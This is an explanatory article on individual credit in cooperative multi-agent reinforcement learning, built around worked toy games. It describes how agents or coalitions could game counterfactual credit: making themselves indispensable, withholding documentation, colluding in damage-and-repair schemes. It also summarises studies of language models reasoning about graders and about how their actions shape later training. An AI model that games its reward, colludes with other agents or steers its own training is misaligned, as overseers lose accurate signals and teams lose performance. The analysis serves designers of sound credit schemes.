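# Can cooperating learning agents manipulate counterfactual credit to shape each other?

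## How a team of learning agents is given individual credit, and what manipulating it would mean

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error while acting in the same environment. Each agent receives observations and chooses actions using its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action for whatever the agent has observed. In the cooperative form, the agents work as a team and their designers give the whole team a single score, such as the output of a factory or how much of a forest escapes a fire. This score, which the designers want to be high, is called the team return (G).

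The team return alone does not tell each agent what to learn, so the designers must also choose the number each agent trains on, which is called its credit. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which reward functions for individual agents will produce a high score for the whole system when each agent's learning algorithm pursues its own reward. They had satellite constellations, communication networks and power grids in mind. They also saw an advantage over economics, because a regulator has to work with the preferences people already have, whereas an engineer writes the agents' rewards from scratch. In their view, the engineer can therefore do without auctions and the other devices economists use to get honest behaviour from self-interested parties. That holds only while an agent's credit and the team return rise and fall together. If some group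 of agents can raise credit without raising the team return, the engineer faces the same problem as the economist.

### Why one reward for everybody teaches slowly

A common way to improve a policy is the policy gradient. The agent acts many times, with some randomness in its choices, and the training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with a reference level. It then makes the action more likely if the reward was above that level and less likely if it was below, regardless of what caused the reward.

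The simplest choice of credit is the shared reward, under which every agent trains on the full team return. It is hard to cheat, since an agent can raise its own reward only by raising everyone's, but it carries very little information about any one agent. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) to fight a simulated fire, and points out that the same shared reward follows a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect.

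This gets worse as the team grows. Suppose each agent, while it is still exploring, adds 0 or 1 to the team return on the toss of a fair coin. Choosing 1 instead of 0 always raises the return by 1. In a team of five, the other four agents vary the return with a standard deviation of 1. In a team of 101, the other hundred vary it with a standard deviation of 5, so an agent needs about 25 times as many trials to see its own effect equally clearly. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, makes the same point about long records of work by teams of language models, but argues it qualitatively and doesn't prove a rate. In the wildfire simulator, when Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm and replaced the shared reward with individual credit computed by replaying the fire, the final burn score (burning time averaged over the map,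 lower being better) fell from 26.6% to 20.9%.

A shared reward also gives agents credit for work they did not do. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) describe "spurious" rewards, which come from teammates' behaviour that the agent cannot see. They also use football to illustrate the "lazy agent". If two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one has become the better shot, the weaker player's attempts lower the average result. The weaker player therefore learns to stop shooting, but still receives the reward for the other's goals.

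Something similar happens in teams of language models. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, studied pairs in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. In some pairings the Solver did better alone, but a shared reward would have sent both models the same signal. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, measured idleness in a comparable pair by hiding one step of the conversation and recording how much the next step changed. Over training, one partner lost influence until it mostly summarised or copied the other, and the pair's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after it. Zhang, Li and colleagues trace part of this to a term in the training objective that favours conversations with fewer turns,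 so the shared reward was not the only cause.

### Credit from a situation that did not happen

The usual remedy is to estimate the reward the team would have received if one agent had been absent or had acted differently. This estimate is the counterfactual term, and there are three standard ways to calculate credit from it.

The difference reward (D) is the team return minus the team return with one agent's action replaced by a null action, a fixed "do nothing" that represents the agent's absence. A counterfactual baseline is the average value of all the agent's possible actions, weighted by its own policy, and is subtracted from the value of the action it chose. The best-known version, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), gets these values from a critic, a learned model that predicts the team return from the situation and the agents' actions, because rerunning the environment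 for every agent takes a lot of computation and is often impossible. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is an agent's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which the team could be assembled.

In each case, credit depends partly on an imagined situation, and agents can affect what that situation would look like. Similarly, an employee who keeps the only copy of the client list will seem very valuable to a manager who imagines the firm without her, even though she has added nothing to its sales.

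### What would count as manipulation

Anyone who has to judge a credit scheme needs answers to three questions:

- **Can one agent gain credit while hurting the team?** A scheme is individually aligned if one agent, acting alone, can raise its credit only by raising the team return.
- **Can a group do so together?** The coalition gain is the most that a group of agents can add to its total credit by changing its actions together. Collusion is coordinated behaviour that raises a group's credit without raising the team return. It need not be intended.
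- **Can one agent steer another's learning?** Steering means acting so as to change what another agent learns, and not only what it does now.

Even if no agent can profitably manipulate credit alone, a group might be able to do so together. Similarly, a single firm that raises its price loses customers, but a cartel of all the firms in a market can raise prices together and profit. Agents also can't avoid influencing how their teammates learn, because teammates are part of the environment in which each agent learns, and as Sunehag and colleagues note, that environment shifts whenever a teammate's behaviour changes. The important question about steering is whether an agent can use this influence to its own advantage.

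### Motive and means

Manipulation requires both a motive and a means. More credit must matter to a policy for some reason, and some behaviour available to the agents must raise credit without raising the team return.

The most basic motive for manipulating credit requires no thought. Training makes whatever preceded high credit more likely, so it reinforces a habit that inflates an agent's credit just as it would a habit of putting out fires. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises this, arguing that patterns inside a network gain influence to the extent that they cause behaviour that training selects. Here a "motivation" is only a model of how the system turns inputs into actions, and doesn't imply that the system wishes for anything. Such a habit may never arise, though. According to the essay, many current models probably finish training without exploiting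 flaws in their reward that they could in theory have exploited, because they never happened to try.

An agent has a further motive to influence a teammate's learning when its reward is summed over many episodes and the teammate keeps learning between them. An agent that learns from single episodes gains nothing by changing a teammate's future habits. Researchers who study opponent shaping deliberately build agents with this longer-term motive.

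Some language models can also reason about their own training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) tracked the company's o3 model through reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. The share of alignment-test transcripts in which the model remarked that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, and explicit reasoning about reward also increased. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that two versions from the same line reasoned about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts, on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) happened to find GLM-5.3 considering how its present actions might shape later training. It seemed to be protecting goals it attributed to its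 developers, and Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. These observations make a deliberate motive plausible in a team of language models, but they all concern single models, and none involves a model considering a teammate's credit.

Selection gives every policy under training something like a motive to manipulate its credit, so in practice the main question is whether it has the means. That depends on the credit scheme and on what the agents can affect. An agent may be able to change what the team would earn without it, the critic's estimate of that amount, or the number of agents who share the credit. We can check much of this on paper before training, but not whether the agents will learn to manipulate credit.

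Finding it also doesn't tell an observer what goals the agents have. Training produces a policy, and observers infer a "goal" from how that policy behaves in new conditions. Brown and Young (2026) did this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then put each agent in mazes with new pairings of objects and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Preferences from a first stage of training also survived a second stage with a different target. If that carries over from single agents in mazes to teams, agents that picked up a habit under an exploitable credit scheme may keep it for some time after the designers repair the scheme.

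The follow-up essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that a system that seeks reward, one with a hidden long-term aim and one with a collection of useful habits can all act identically in training, so their behaviour there is not enough to distinguish them. Similarly, two agents that have learned to keep each other's credit high might be pursuing credit, or might just have a routine that happened to be rewarded. To find out which, one would have to change the credit rule and watch what they do.

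### The two-methods game

A small example lets us compare the schemes by hand. Two agents, A and B, have ten orders to fill, and each can work in one of two ways. An independent worker completes every order it takes on. An interlocked worker does half the job and leaves the rest in a form that only a partner using the same method can finish.

Two independent workers fill all ten orders, and so does one independent worker alone, who has time for the lot. Two interlocked workers spoil one order in the handover and fill nine. If the methods are mixed, the agents split the orders, the independent worker completes five and the other five stay half done. An interlocked worker alone completes nothing. Absence here means that the null action takes the place of the agent's choice. The team return is the number of orders filled:

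| Team return (G) | B independent | B interlocked | B absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A independent** | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| **A interlocked** | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| **A absent** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With both agents working, the interlocked team is only one order worse than the independent team, but it is far more fragile. If a crash or lost connection removes either agent, the interlocked team's return falls from 9 to 0, while the independent team loses nothing. This difference makes each interlocked agent look indispensable and each independent agent look superfluous, so credit based on an agent's absence can favour the worse arrangement. How much it does so depends on the credit scheme.

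Neither team gains by changing one member at a time, since a lone switch lowers the return from 10 to 5 in the independent team and from 9 to 5 in the interlocked one. Even under a plain shared reward, the arrangement a pair ends up in therefore depends on what each agent encounters while learning. Suppose A works interlocked 70% of the time and B tries both methods. B's independent rounds return an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, and its interlocked rounds 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8, so the policy gradient moves B towards interlocking. This happens whenever A interlocks in more than five rounds out of nine. B has learned correctly from its own experience, but the pair is moving towards a return of 9 when 10 was possible.

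The opposite starting point is much safer. If both agents normally work independently and each tries interlocking in one round out of a hundred, chosen at random, their attempts will coincide about once in 10,000 rounds. In nearly all other attempts, only one agent will try it, so the team will lose five orders and that agent will learn to stop. Agents that can exchange messages before they act do not have to wait for their attempts to coincide by chance.

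## Is the counterfactual a baseline or a reward?

Whether agents that can talk in advance gain by switching together to interlocked work depends on the credit scheme, and first on how the training algorithm uses the counterfactual term. The algorithm can use the term as a baseline for judging one action, so that it enters only the update for that action. Or it can give the agent the whole difference as a reward at every step and add up these rewards over the episode, so that early actions also get credit for what comes later. The subtraction looks the same in both cases, but the reward can give an agent a strong reason to hurt the team, while the baseline gives it none as long as one condition holds.

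### Why a baseline does not change what an agent learns

The policy gradient has a short formula. Write π(a) for the probability that the agent takes action a in a given situation. After each trial, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by an amount proportional to

G · ∇log π(a)

where G is the team return and ∇log π(a) is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make action a more likely. On average, these changes point in the direction in which the expected team return rises fastest.

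Now subtract from G an amount b that does not depend on the agent's action. The average change in the parameters then differs by the average of b · ∇log π(a), which is

Σ π(a) · b · ∇log π(a) = b · Σ ∇π(a) = b · ∇ Σ π(a) = b · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all the agent's possible actions. The first step holds because ∇log π(a) is ∇π(a) divided by π(a), and the last step holds because the action probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

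For example, suppose an agent interlocks in 80% of rounds, and a single parameter, the log-odds of interlocking, sets that rate. The push on the parameter is proportional to one minus the probability of the action taken. Subtracting b pushes the policy away from interlocking with a force of 0.2b in 80% of rounds, and away from independent work with a force of 0.8b in the other 20%. Each push averages 0.16b per round, so they cancel. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a baseline "can be anything that is not dependent on the agent's action".

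### COMA in the two-methods game

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, built COMA on this result. Besides avoiding extra simulations, it needs no default action, which is often hard to choose. If u stands for what the teammates did at the same moment, COMA's credit for action a is

Q(a, u) − Σ π(a′) · Q(a′, u)

where Q is the return that the critic predicts. The sum is the counterfactual baseline. It keeps the teammates' actions fixed and does not depend on a, so the proof applies.

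If we average this credit over the agent's own choices, the two terms are equal, so the result is zero. This holds in every situation, for every policy and whatever the teammates do. An agent therefore cannot keep its average credit above zero by making itself hard to replace.

In the two-methods game, let p be A's chance of working interlocked and q its partner's. With an exact critic, COMA gives A the following credit:

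| A's credit under COMA | B interlocked | B independent |
|---|---|---|
| **A interlocked** | 4(1 − p) | −5(1 − p) |
| **A independent** | −4p | 5p |

A's average credit is zero in each column. Its policy changes according to the gap between the rows, which is 4 in favour of interlocking when B interlocks and 5 against it when B works independently. If B interlocks with probability q, the average advantage of interlocking is 4q − 5(1 − q) = 9q − 5. Under the shared reward, interlocking averages 9q + 5(1 − q) and independent work averages 5q + 10(1 − q), so the difference is also 9q − 5.

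COMA therefore moves A towards the worse arrangement under the same conditions as the shared reward does. Foerster and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions about the critic and the speed of learning, that COMA converges to a local maximum of the expected return, a point where no small change in the policies increases that return. The interlocked pair, with its return of 9, is such a point with or without the counterfactual baseline.

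COMA's baseline gives each agent a clearer signal. In the earlier example of 101 agents that each add 0 or 1, the baseline accounts for the actions of the other hundred, so subtracting it removes all the variation they cause. With an exact critic, an agent's credit is +0.5 whenever it adds 1 and −0.5 whenever it adds 0. In four kinds of battle in the video game StarCraft, Foerster and colleagues recorded average win rates of 87%, 81%, 82% and 47% for COMA, compared with 83%, 71%, 76% and 39% for a version whose baseline was a general estimate of the situation's value. Neither baseline depends on the agent's own action, so the improvement probably came from less noise rather than a different goal.

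The same formula causes a problem when used as a reward, as Wolpert and Tumer had earlier proposed under the name "aristocrat utility". Some learning algorithms store an estimate of how much reward each action brings. If B interlocks, interlocking gives A a credit of 2 when p is 0.5 but only 0.4 once p has risen to 0.9, so the stored estimates go out of date as A learns. Foerster and colleagues call this a self-consistency problem. COMA avoids it because its baseline adds nothing to the expected gradient, and the difference in credit between A's two actions stays at 4.

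### What the subtracted term may depend on

If b does depend on the agent's action, the terms in the proof no longer cancel. Training then pushes the agent partly towards actions that make b small, so the agent can raise its credit by making the team do badly in the imagined case where it is absent.

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) works out which information a baseline may use. In its example, Alice joins a football game with strangers and plays poorly, but her team wins because her partner Megan turns out to be excellent. An ordinary policy gradient reinforces Alice's mistakes. A baseline that takes Megan's skill into account would predict a win, so Alice's credit would be close to zero. The baseline may use Megan's skill, even though Alice learned about it only afterwards, because Alice's actions did not affect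 it.

A baseline biases the gradient if it uses later information that the agent's action affected. In the extreme case, the baseline includes the action itself and predicts that action's average return. Subtracting it leaves every action with zero credit on average, so the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues remove the bias by multiplying the baseline by the ratio of the action's probability under the policy to its probability given the later information. This can add noise, and it works only if the later information does not rule out any action the agent might have taken.

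Teammates who act at the same moment cannot have reacted to the agent, but teammates who act later can. Suppose A chooses first and B, who sees the choice, always copies it. The team earns 9 if A interlocks and 10 if A works independently, so A should learn to work independently. Now apply COMA's formula, which was meant for simultaneous choices, and keep B's actual choice fixed:

- If A interlocks, the baseline combines the actual 9 with the 5 the team would get if A alone had worked independently. A's credit is 4(1 − p).
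- If A works independently, the baseline combines the actual 10 with the 5 the team would get if A alone had interlocked. A's credit is 5p.

Both credits are positive because the formula compares each choice with a mismatch that B would never have allowed. The pull towards interlocking is 4(1 − p) − 5p = 4 − 9p, but it should be 9 − 10 = −1. If A starts mostly independent, it drifts towards interlocking and settles at p = 4/9, where the team averages about 9.56.

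*COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for teams that act in a fixed order. Its baseline depends only on what happened before the agent's turn, and it averages over the agent's possible actions and later teammates' reactions to each. For A, the baseline is 9p + 10(1 − p), and the pull towards interlocking is −1, as it should be. The agent's credit then covers both its direct contribution and its downstream effect, the change it causes in what later agents do.

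To avoid extra runs, Deshmukh and colleagues fit the team return as a sum of contributions, one per agent, and sample imagined continuations from the current policies. The bias disappears if the fit is exact. A simple sum cannot describe the two-methods game in general, because the value of a method depends on the partner's choice, but Deshmukh and colleagues also extend the model with terms for pairs of agents.

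### A Thinker with a baseline and a Solver without one

Li and colleagues state the independence condition for teams of language models in a theorem about their method, CCPO. Subtracting the reward the team would get without an agent leaves that agent's expected gradient unchanged if, given the prompt and the other agents' parameters, that reward does not depend on anything the agent wrote in the current run.

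Their Thinker meets this condition. The counterfactual score comes from a separate run in which the Solver answers the bare prompt without the Thinker's reasoning. Nothing the Thinker writes in the current run can make that answer worse.

The Solver has no comparable counterfactual, because without it there is no final answer to score. Counting a missing answer as zero would just give the Solver the full team return. Li and colleagues instead train the Solver on a mixture of two scores, one for the joint answer and one for the answer it gives alone. The Thinker's record in past runs sets the weights, and so affects what the Solver learns. The two scores have equal weight if the Thinker's average contribution is zero, and the joint score gains weight as that average rises relative to how much the contribution varies.

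The theorem does not cover that kind of influence because it takes the other agents' parameters as given. Suppose the Thinker's behavior gradually made the Solver less able to answer alone. The baseline would fall in later runs and the Thinker's credit would look larger, but the lower baseline would still not change the direction in which each run trains the Thinker.

### What normalising the credit changes

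The theorem covers the raw difference between the two scores, but CCPO trains on a transformed version. It first rescales the difference using running averages and squashes it into the range from −1 to 1. It then compares each run with the others on the same prompt (four in the experiments) by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Li and colleagues note that running averages and normalisers also have to be independent of the agent's actions. Strictly, the group's statistics are not, because each run contributes to the mean and standard deviation used to judge it.

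Including a run in its own mean does little harm, because it shrinks the average update without changing its direction. If four runs have credits of 9, 5, 5 and 5, the best run is 3 above the mean of all four and 4 above the mean of the other three. With four runs, the first difference is always three quarters of the second. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) leave each alternative out of its own baseline and prove that the estimate is unbiased, provided the runs are independent and their number does not depend on the results.

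Dividing by the group's standard deviation is a more serious problem, because it discards the size of the difference in return. Suppose the algorithm compares two runs on each task, one where an agent follows some habit and one where it doesn't. The habit raises the team return by 1 on three tasks out of five and lowers it by 4 on the other two. It therefore lowers the return by 1 per task on average, and training on the raw difference would teach the agent to drop it. After the division, the better run in each pair gets the same positive credit and the worse run the same negative credit, however large the gap. Training then reinforces the habit, because the run with the habit is better on three tasks out of five. This can also happen under a shared reward. An agent that can tell the tasks apart may learn to use the habit only where it helps.

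Squashing can shift the weight between tasks in a similar way. Dividing by the spread of a whole batch has a milder effect. In Moghaddasi's wildfire experiments, the learning algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) divides this way, so multiplying every agent's credit by the same constant would leave its training signal unchanged.

### When stepwise credit is added up as reward

A baseline can be independent of the action it is used to evaluate and still depend on an earlier action. This dependence matters a great deal if the algorithm adds up the differences and uses the total to train earlier actions, but not if each subtraction affects only the update for its own step.

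Suppose a software team works in two steps. At step 1, nobody earns anything, and one agent can document its work or keep the details to itself. At step 2, the team earns 10 with the documentation and 9 without it, because the agent's teammates then make more mistakes. If the agent were absent at step 2, its teammates would earn 8 with the documentation and 2 without it. The scheme gives the agent a difference reward at each step.

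| Choice at step 1 | Team return | Return with the agent absent at step 2 | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Document** | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| **Withhold** | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Withholding lowers the team's reward by 1 and raises the agent's own credit by 5, and the agent can do it without another agent's help. By the definition given earlier, a scheme that adds up one-step difference rewards is therefore not individually aligned.

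The credit at step 2 works for training the agent's action at that step. By then the documentation either exists or doesn't, and the agent's action can't change the 8 or the 2. At step 1 the agent can still choose between the 8 and the 2, so the same number isn't a baseline for that step.

Removing the agent from the start of the episode fixes this. Suppose the team would earn 2 if the agent had never been there. This baseline is the same whatever the agent does, so documenting earns 10 − 2 = 8 and withholding earns 9 − 2 = 7. Any other constant would leave the same gap of 1 in favour of documenting. COMA's approach also works here. Its critic predicts the return to the end of the episode, so if the agent documents with probability d, the baseline for its choice at step 1 is 9 + d. Documenting then earns 1 − d and withholding earns −d, again a gap of 1.

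Designers still have a good reason to add up credit across steps. In the wildfire simulator, each agent's credit is the burning that its treatment prevents in a single step. Moving earns no credit, so a crew would have no reason to travel to the fire unless the algorithm also counted the credit it earned after arriving. In principle, the simulator has the same weakness as the software team, because a crew that lets a fire grow can earn more credit later by preventing more burning.

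Moghaddasi reports no such behaviour, and agents trained on this credit did better than those trained on the shared reward in all eight paired comparisons. If the incentive had an effect, the clearer signal outweighed it. One-step credit also undervalues a fireline, a strip of cleared ground, because it blocks most of the spread later. On one fire chosen in advance, the trained ground crews favoured putting water directly on the flames. This fits the explanation, but one fire is weak evidence. Moghaddasi suggests replaying several steps to credit firelines for their later effects.

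### What to remove, and for how long

Designers also have to decide what takes the agent's place in the imagined situation. In the two-methods game, suppose B interlocks and A interlocks half the time. Three possible replacements for A's action give the following credit:

| Replacement for A's action | Counterfactual term | Credit if A interlocks | Credit if A works independently |
|---|---|---|---|
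| **Null action** | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| **A new draw from A's own policy** | 7 | 2 | −2 |
| **Independent work as the default** | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The gap between A's options is 4 every time. For a single agent making a single choice, the replacement changes the level of credit but not which action training favours. The level matters when the algorithm adds up credit over time or compares agents, or when several agents can change the counterfactual term together.

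Removing a whole agent works much like a null action. Chen and colleagues analyse deleting one agent's message and letting the others continue. The later agents then read something they would hardly ever see in a normal run, such as an empty space where a plan should be. Deletion therefore measures the value of the agent's presence. It shifts the credit of every message the agent could have written at that point by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. But the shift varies between points in the run, and more data does not reduce it, so this credit is a poor guide to which agent or step contributed most.

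Drawing a new action from the agent's own policy avoids this, because teammates see the kind of message they are used to. But credit then averages to zero, so it cannot show whether the team needs the agent at all.

How long the replacement lasts can matter more than what it is. Moghaddasi compared three ways to remove an agent's contribution in 256 cases: deleting its treatment of the fire, replacing its action with the same move but no treatment, and making it stand still. All three gave the same immediate credit in every case, but the agents sometimes carried different states into the next step. Compared with deletion, each of the other two changed the water supply in 15 cases and a refill timer in three, and standing still also changed positions in 243. A designer who looks one step ahead can use any of the three, but they could produce different credit in a longer replay.

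The documentation example suggests how long the imagined run has to be. It must branch off from the real run no later than the earliest action that the credit is used to train. Total credit for an episode therefore requires imagining the whole episode without the agent, whereas credit for one message requires only a branch just before that message. In both cases, teammates have to react to what happens in the imagined run instead of repeating what they did in the real one.

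Replay can do this without a critic's predictions. Chen and colleagues return a team of language models to the point just before one message, sample several alternative messages from the same agent's policy, and let the later agents finish the task each time. They compare each alternative's average reward with that of the others. Because the runs share their opening, replay can require fewer messages than separate runs. In a two-agent team, two first messages with four continuations each require ten messages, while eight separate runs require sixteen.

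Replay needs a record of everything that affects what happens next, including tool call results, memory contents and the decision about which agent acts next. If something is truly random, the replay can draw it again, but this adds noise. Chen and colleagues offer no guarantee when something relevant, such as a change in an outside system, is neither recorded nor can be redrawn.

Even an unbiased replay can be too noisy to use. Chen and colleagues split their continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the alternative messages in the same order. For the opening message, the correlation was 0.64 in a two-agent chain and 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, mainly because the opening message of the longer chain had so little effect on the result. In the wildfire simulator, the variance of the credit was 934 times as large when the real and imagined steps used separate random numbers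 instead of the same ones. With separate random numbers, 46.9% of the credit values were negative, although treating a fire in that simulator can never make it burn more.

Teams that keep files or memories from one episode to the next need an earlier branch point. If an agent withheld its documentation last week, a replay that removes the agent from the start of today's episode still begins with last week's undocumented code. The team in the replay does badly because of that code, which raises the agent's credit today. The counterfactual term is still a valid baseline as long as the algorithm trains only today's actions on that credit. If the algorithm adds up credit across episodes, it again rewards the agent for withholding documentation.

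## Difference rewards: safe against one agent, open to a group

When all the agents make a single decision at the same moment, the timing problems of stepwise credit disappear. Under the difference reward, no agent acting alone can then raise its credit without raising the team return. Two agents that change their behaviour together often can, and in the two-methods game both gain credit this way.

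### The wonderful life utility

The difference reward comes from research at NASA in the late 1990s on large systems of learning agents with little central control. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, gave it this form:

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(0_i, a_−i)

Here a_i is agent i's action, a_−i is the other agents' actions, and 0_i is agent i's null action. This reward is called the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which an angel shows a man what his town would be like if he had never been born.

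Difference rewards are meant to be factored and to have high learnability. A reward is factored if, when only one agent changes its behaviour, that agent's reward rises exactly when the team return rises. A factored scheme is therefore individually aligned. Learnability measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own behaviour compared with everyone else's. The shared reward is factored, but its learnability is poor in a large team.

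The test case was a bar that is pleasant only when moderately full. Every week, each of 168 agents picked one of seven nights to attend. A night's value rose with attendance up to six people and then fell, and the team return was the sum of the nights' values. With the shared reward, the agents took 6,500 weeks to settle on the best result, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. When only one night counted towards the return, they took five times as long with the shared reward as with the difference reward.

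Wolpert and colleagues also tried dividing each night's value equally among the agents who came. Equal division did worst, because agents crowded into the same nights and spoiled them. In a typical run, the weekly return after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the shared reward and 3.25 with equal division.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) added the aristocrat utility, which uses the same formula as COMA. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (Tumer and Wolpert) gives the general rule that a reward is factored if it equals the team return minus any quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action. Multiplying such a reward by a positive constant keeps it factored.

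### Why one agent cannot profit alone

The proof takes one line. Suppose agent i switches from action a to action a′ while its teammates do the same as before. The subtracted term does not contain agent i's action, so it is the same both times and cancels:

D_i(a′) − D_i(a) = G(a′, a_−i) − G(a, a_−i)

The agent's credit changes by exactly as much as the team return does. This holds for any team return and any number of agents, regardless of how clever the agents are or what they are trying to do.

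If the agent's action has later consequences, the subtraction has to remove those too. Wolpert and colleagues do this by resetting the action's "effect set", which includes every later state, of any agent, that the action influenced. One-step difference rewards leave those effects in place, which is why the agent in the earlier example gained by withholding documentation.

As Wolpert and colleagues point out, the definition of "factored" also doesn't cover changes by several agents at once, or the effect of one agent's change on another's reward. They considered a different requirement, that any change which raises every agent's reward must also raise the team return. They rejected it as a design rule because equal division in the bar meets it and still gives terrible results. The difference reward is factored but, as the two-methods game shows, doesn't meet that requirement.

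### What a group can gain

For a group of k agents, adding up the difference rewards gives:

total credit = k · G − (sum of the members' counterfactual terms)

No member can change its own counterfactual term, but members can lower each other's, because each term depends on what the other members do. If they change their actions together, their total credit rises whenever their average counterfactual term falls by more than the team return does.

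This requires the agents' work to interact, so that one agent's behaviour changes how much the team would lose without another. When each agent just adds 0 or 1 to the return, one agent's action changes the real return and a partner's counterfactual return by the same amount, so it has no effect on the partner's credit. The group's total credit then moves one for one with the team return.

The shared reward has no counterfactual terms, so the group's total is k · G. The group can therefore raise its credit only by raising the team return. Subtracting a fixed number from each agent's reward would be equally safe.

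The counterfactual term filters out noise from teammates because it varies with their actions, and this dependence also lets them manipulate it. A term that no teammate could affect, such as a fixed number, would be safe against every group, but it would remove none of the variation that teammates cause in the signal.

Letting agents coordinate helps when they share a reward. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (2023) studies joint actions that no group of up to k agents can improve by changing together. In its example of 20 agents choosing which resources to cover, the guaranteed share of the best possible result grows with k. If the whole team can change together, *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) puts the guarantee at 100%. In the two-methods game, a pair training on the shared reward and stuck in interlocked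 work would each earn 10 instead of 9 by switching together to independent work.

### Why the worse team earns more in the two-methods game

The difference reward reverses that incentive. Either independent worker could have filled all ten orders alone, so each has a credit of 10 − 10 = 0. Neither interlocked worker could have completed anything alone, so each has a credit of 9 − 0 = 9. The full table is:

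| Credit of A, credit of B | B independent | B interlocked |
|---|---|---|
| **A independent** | 0, 0 | 5, −5 |
| **A interlocked** | −5, 5 | 9, 9 |

Both matching arrangements are Nash equilibria, so neither agent can gain by switching alone. Switching lowers an independent worker's reward from 0 to −5 and an interlocked worker's from 9 to 5. Individual alignment implies these losses, because either switch also lowers the team return.

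If both independent workers switch together, the team loses one order, but the pair's total credit rises from 0 to 18. Credit rises because twice the team return falls only from 20 to 18, while the sum of the two counterfactual terms falls from 20 to 0. Each agent gets half of the gain directly, so neither has to give the other some of its reward to get it to take part.

Tumer and Wolpert had already observed that when every agent is doing the best it can given the others, no agent can raise the team return by changing alone, but several agents changing at once may still raise it. Both equilibria fit this description, and the difference reward is higher at the one with the lower team return.

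Higher credit does not by itself attract agents that learn separately, because an agent's two options differ by the same amount as under the shared reward. It matters when agents can switch together, or when the training process compares whole groups by the credit they receive.

Agents can use messages to switch together. Suppose B works independently unless A proposes interlocking, in which case B agrees. If the algorithm trains A's message on the credit from the work that follows, A gets 9 for proposing and 0 for staying silent. This is the stepwise mistake again, and starting the counterfactual before the message is sent corrects it. Without A, B would have heard no proposal and filled all ten orders alone, so A's credit for proposing is 9 − 10 = −1.

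That correction protects the team only against A acting alone. If B also changes its habits and interlocks whether or not anyone proposes it, B would complete nothing without A. Both agents then earn 9 again, even with the longer counterfactual.

### When one agent has to make a sacrifice

In other cases, one member of the group loses by taking part. Suppose A can cause damage that B can repair. The team earns 10 if there is no damage, 9 if A causes damage and B repairs it, and 2 if the damage stays. A's null action causes no damage, and B's null action repairs nothing.

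| What happens | Team return | A's credit | B's credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No damage** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Damage, repaired** | 9 | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| **Damage, not repaired** | 2 | −8 | 0 | −8 |

B gets credit for preventing a loss of 7 and none of the blame for the damage. Together, the agents gain 6 while the team loses 1. But A loses 1, so it will not cause damage unless it gets something in return. If B gives A something worth between 1 and 7, both end up better off, just as a glazier could profit by paying someone to break windows.

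Agents in training usually can't transfer credit to each other, but other arrangements can have the same effect. Suppose the training process compares several networks, runs copies of each in every role, and keeps the network whose copies earn the most credit in total. A network that damages and repairs averages 3 per copy, while an honest one averages 0. Sharing weights without this selection is not enough, because the policy gradient for A's choice is still based on A's credit of −1.

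Repeated interaction can also replace a payment. Suppose A and B swap roles every round and train on their total credit over rounds. An agent that causes damage loses 1 unit of credit now and gains 7 in the next round, when its partner does the same for it. If a single refusal ends the arrangement permanently, an agent gains more by continuing as long as it values credit in the next round at more than one seventh of credit now.

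Sometimes an agent can do the favour without lowering its own credit. Suppose A fills all ten orders while B stands by, ready to take over. Both have a credit of 0, because the team would still earn 10 if either one were removed. If B stops standing by, the return is still 10, but A's credit rises to 10 while B's stays at 0. B neither gains nor loses by this, so a very small favour from A would be enough to persuade it. The change doesn't affect the team return until A fails.

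### The same formula in economics

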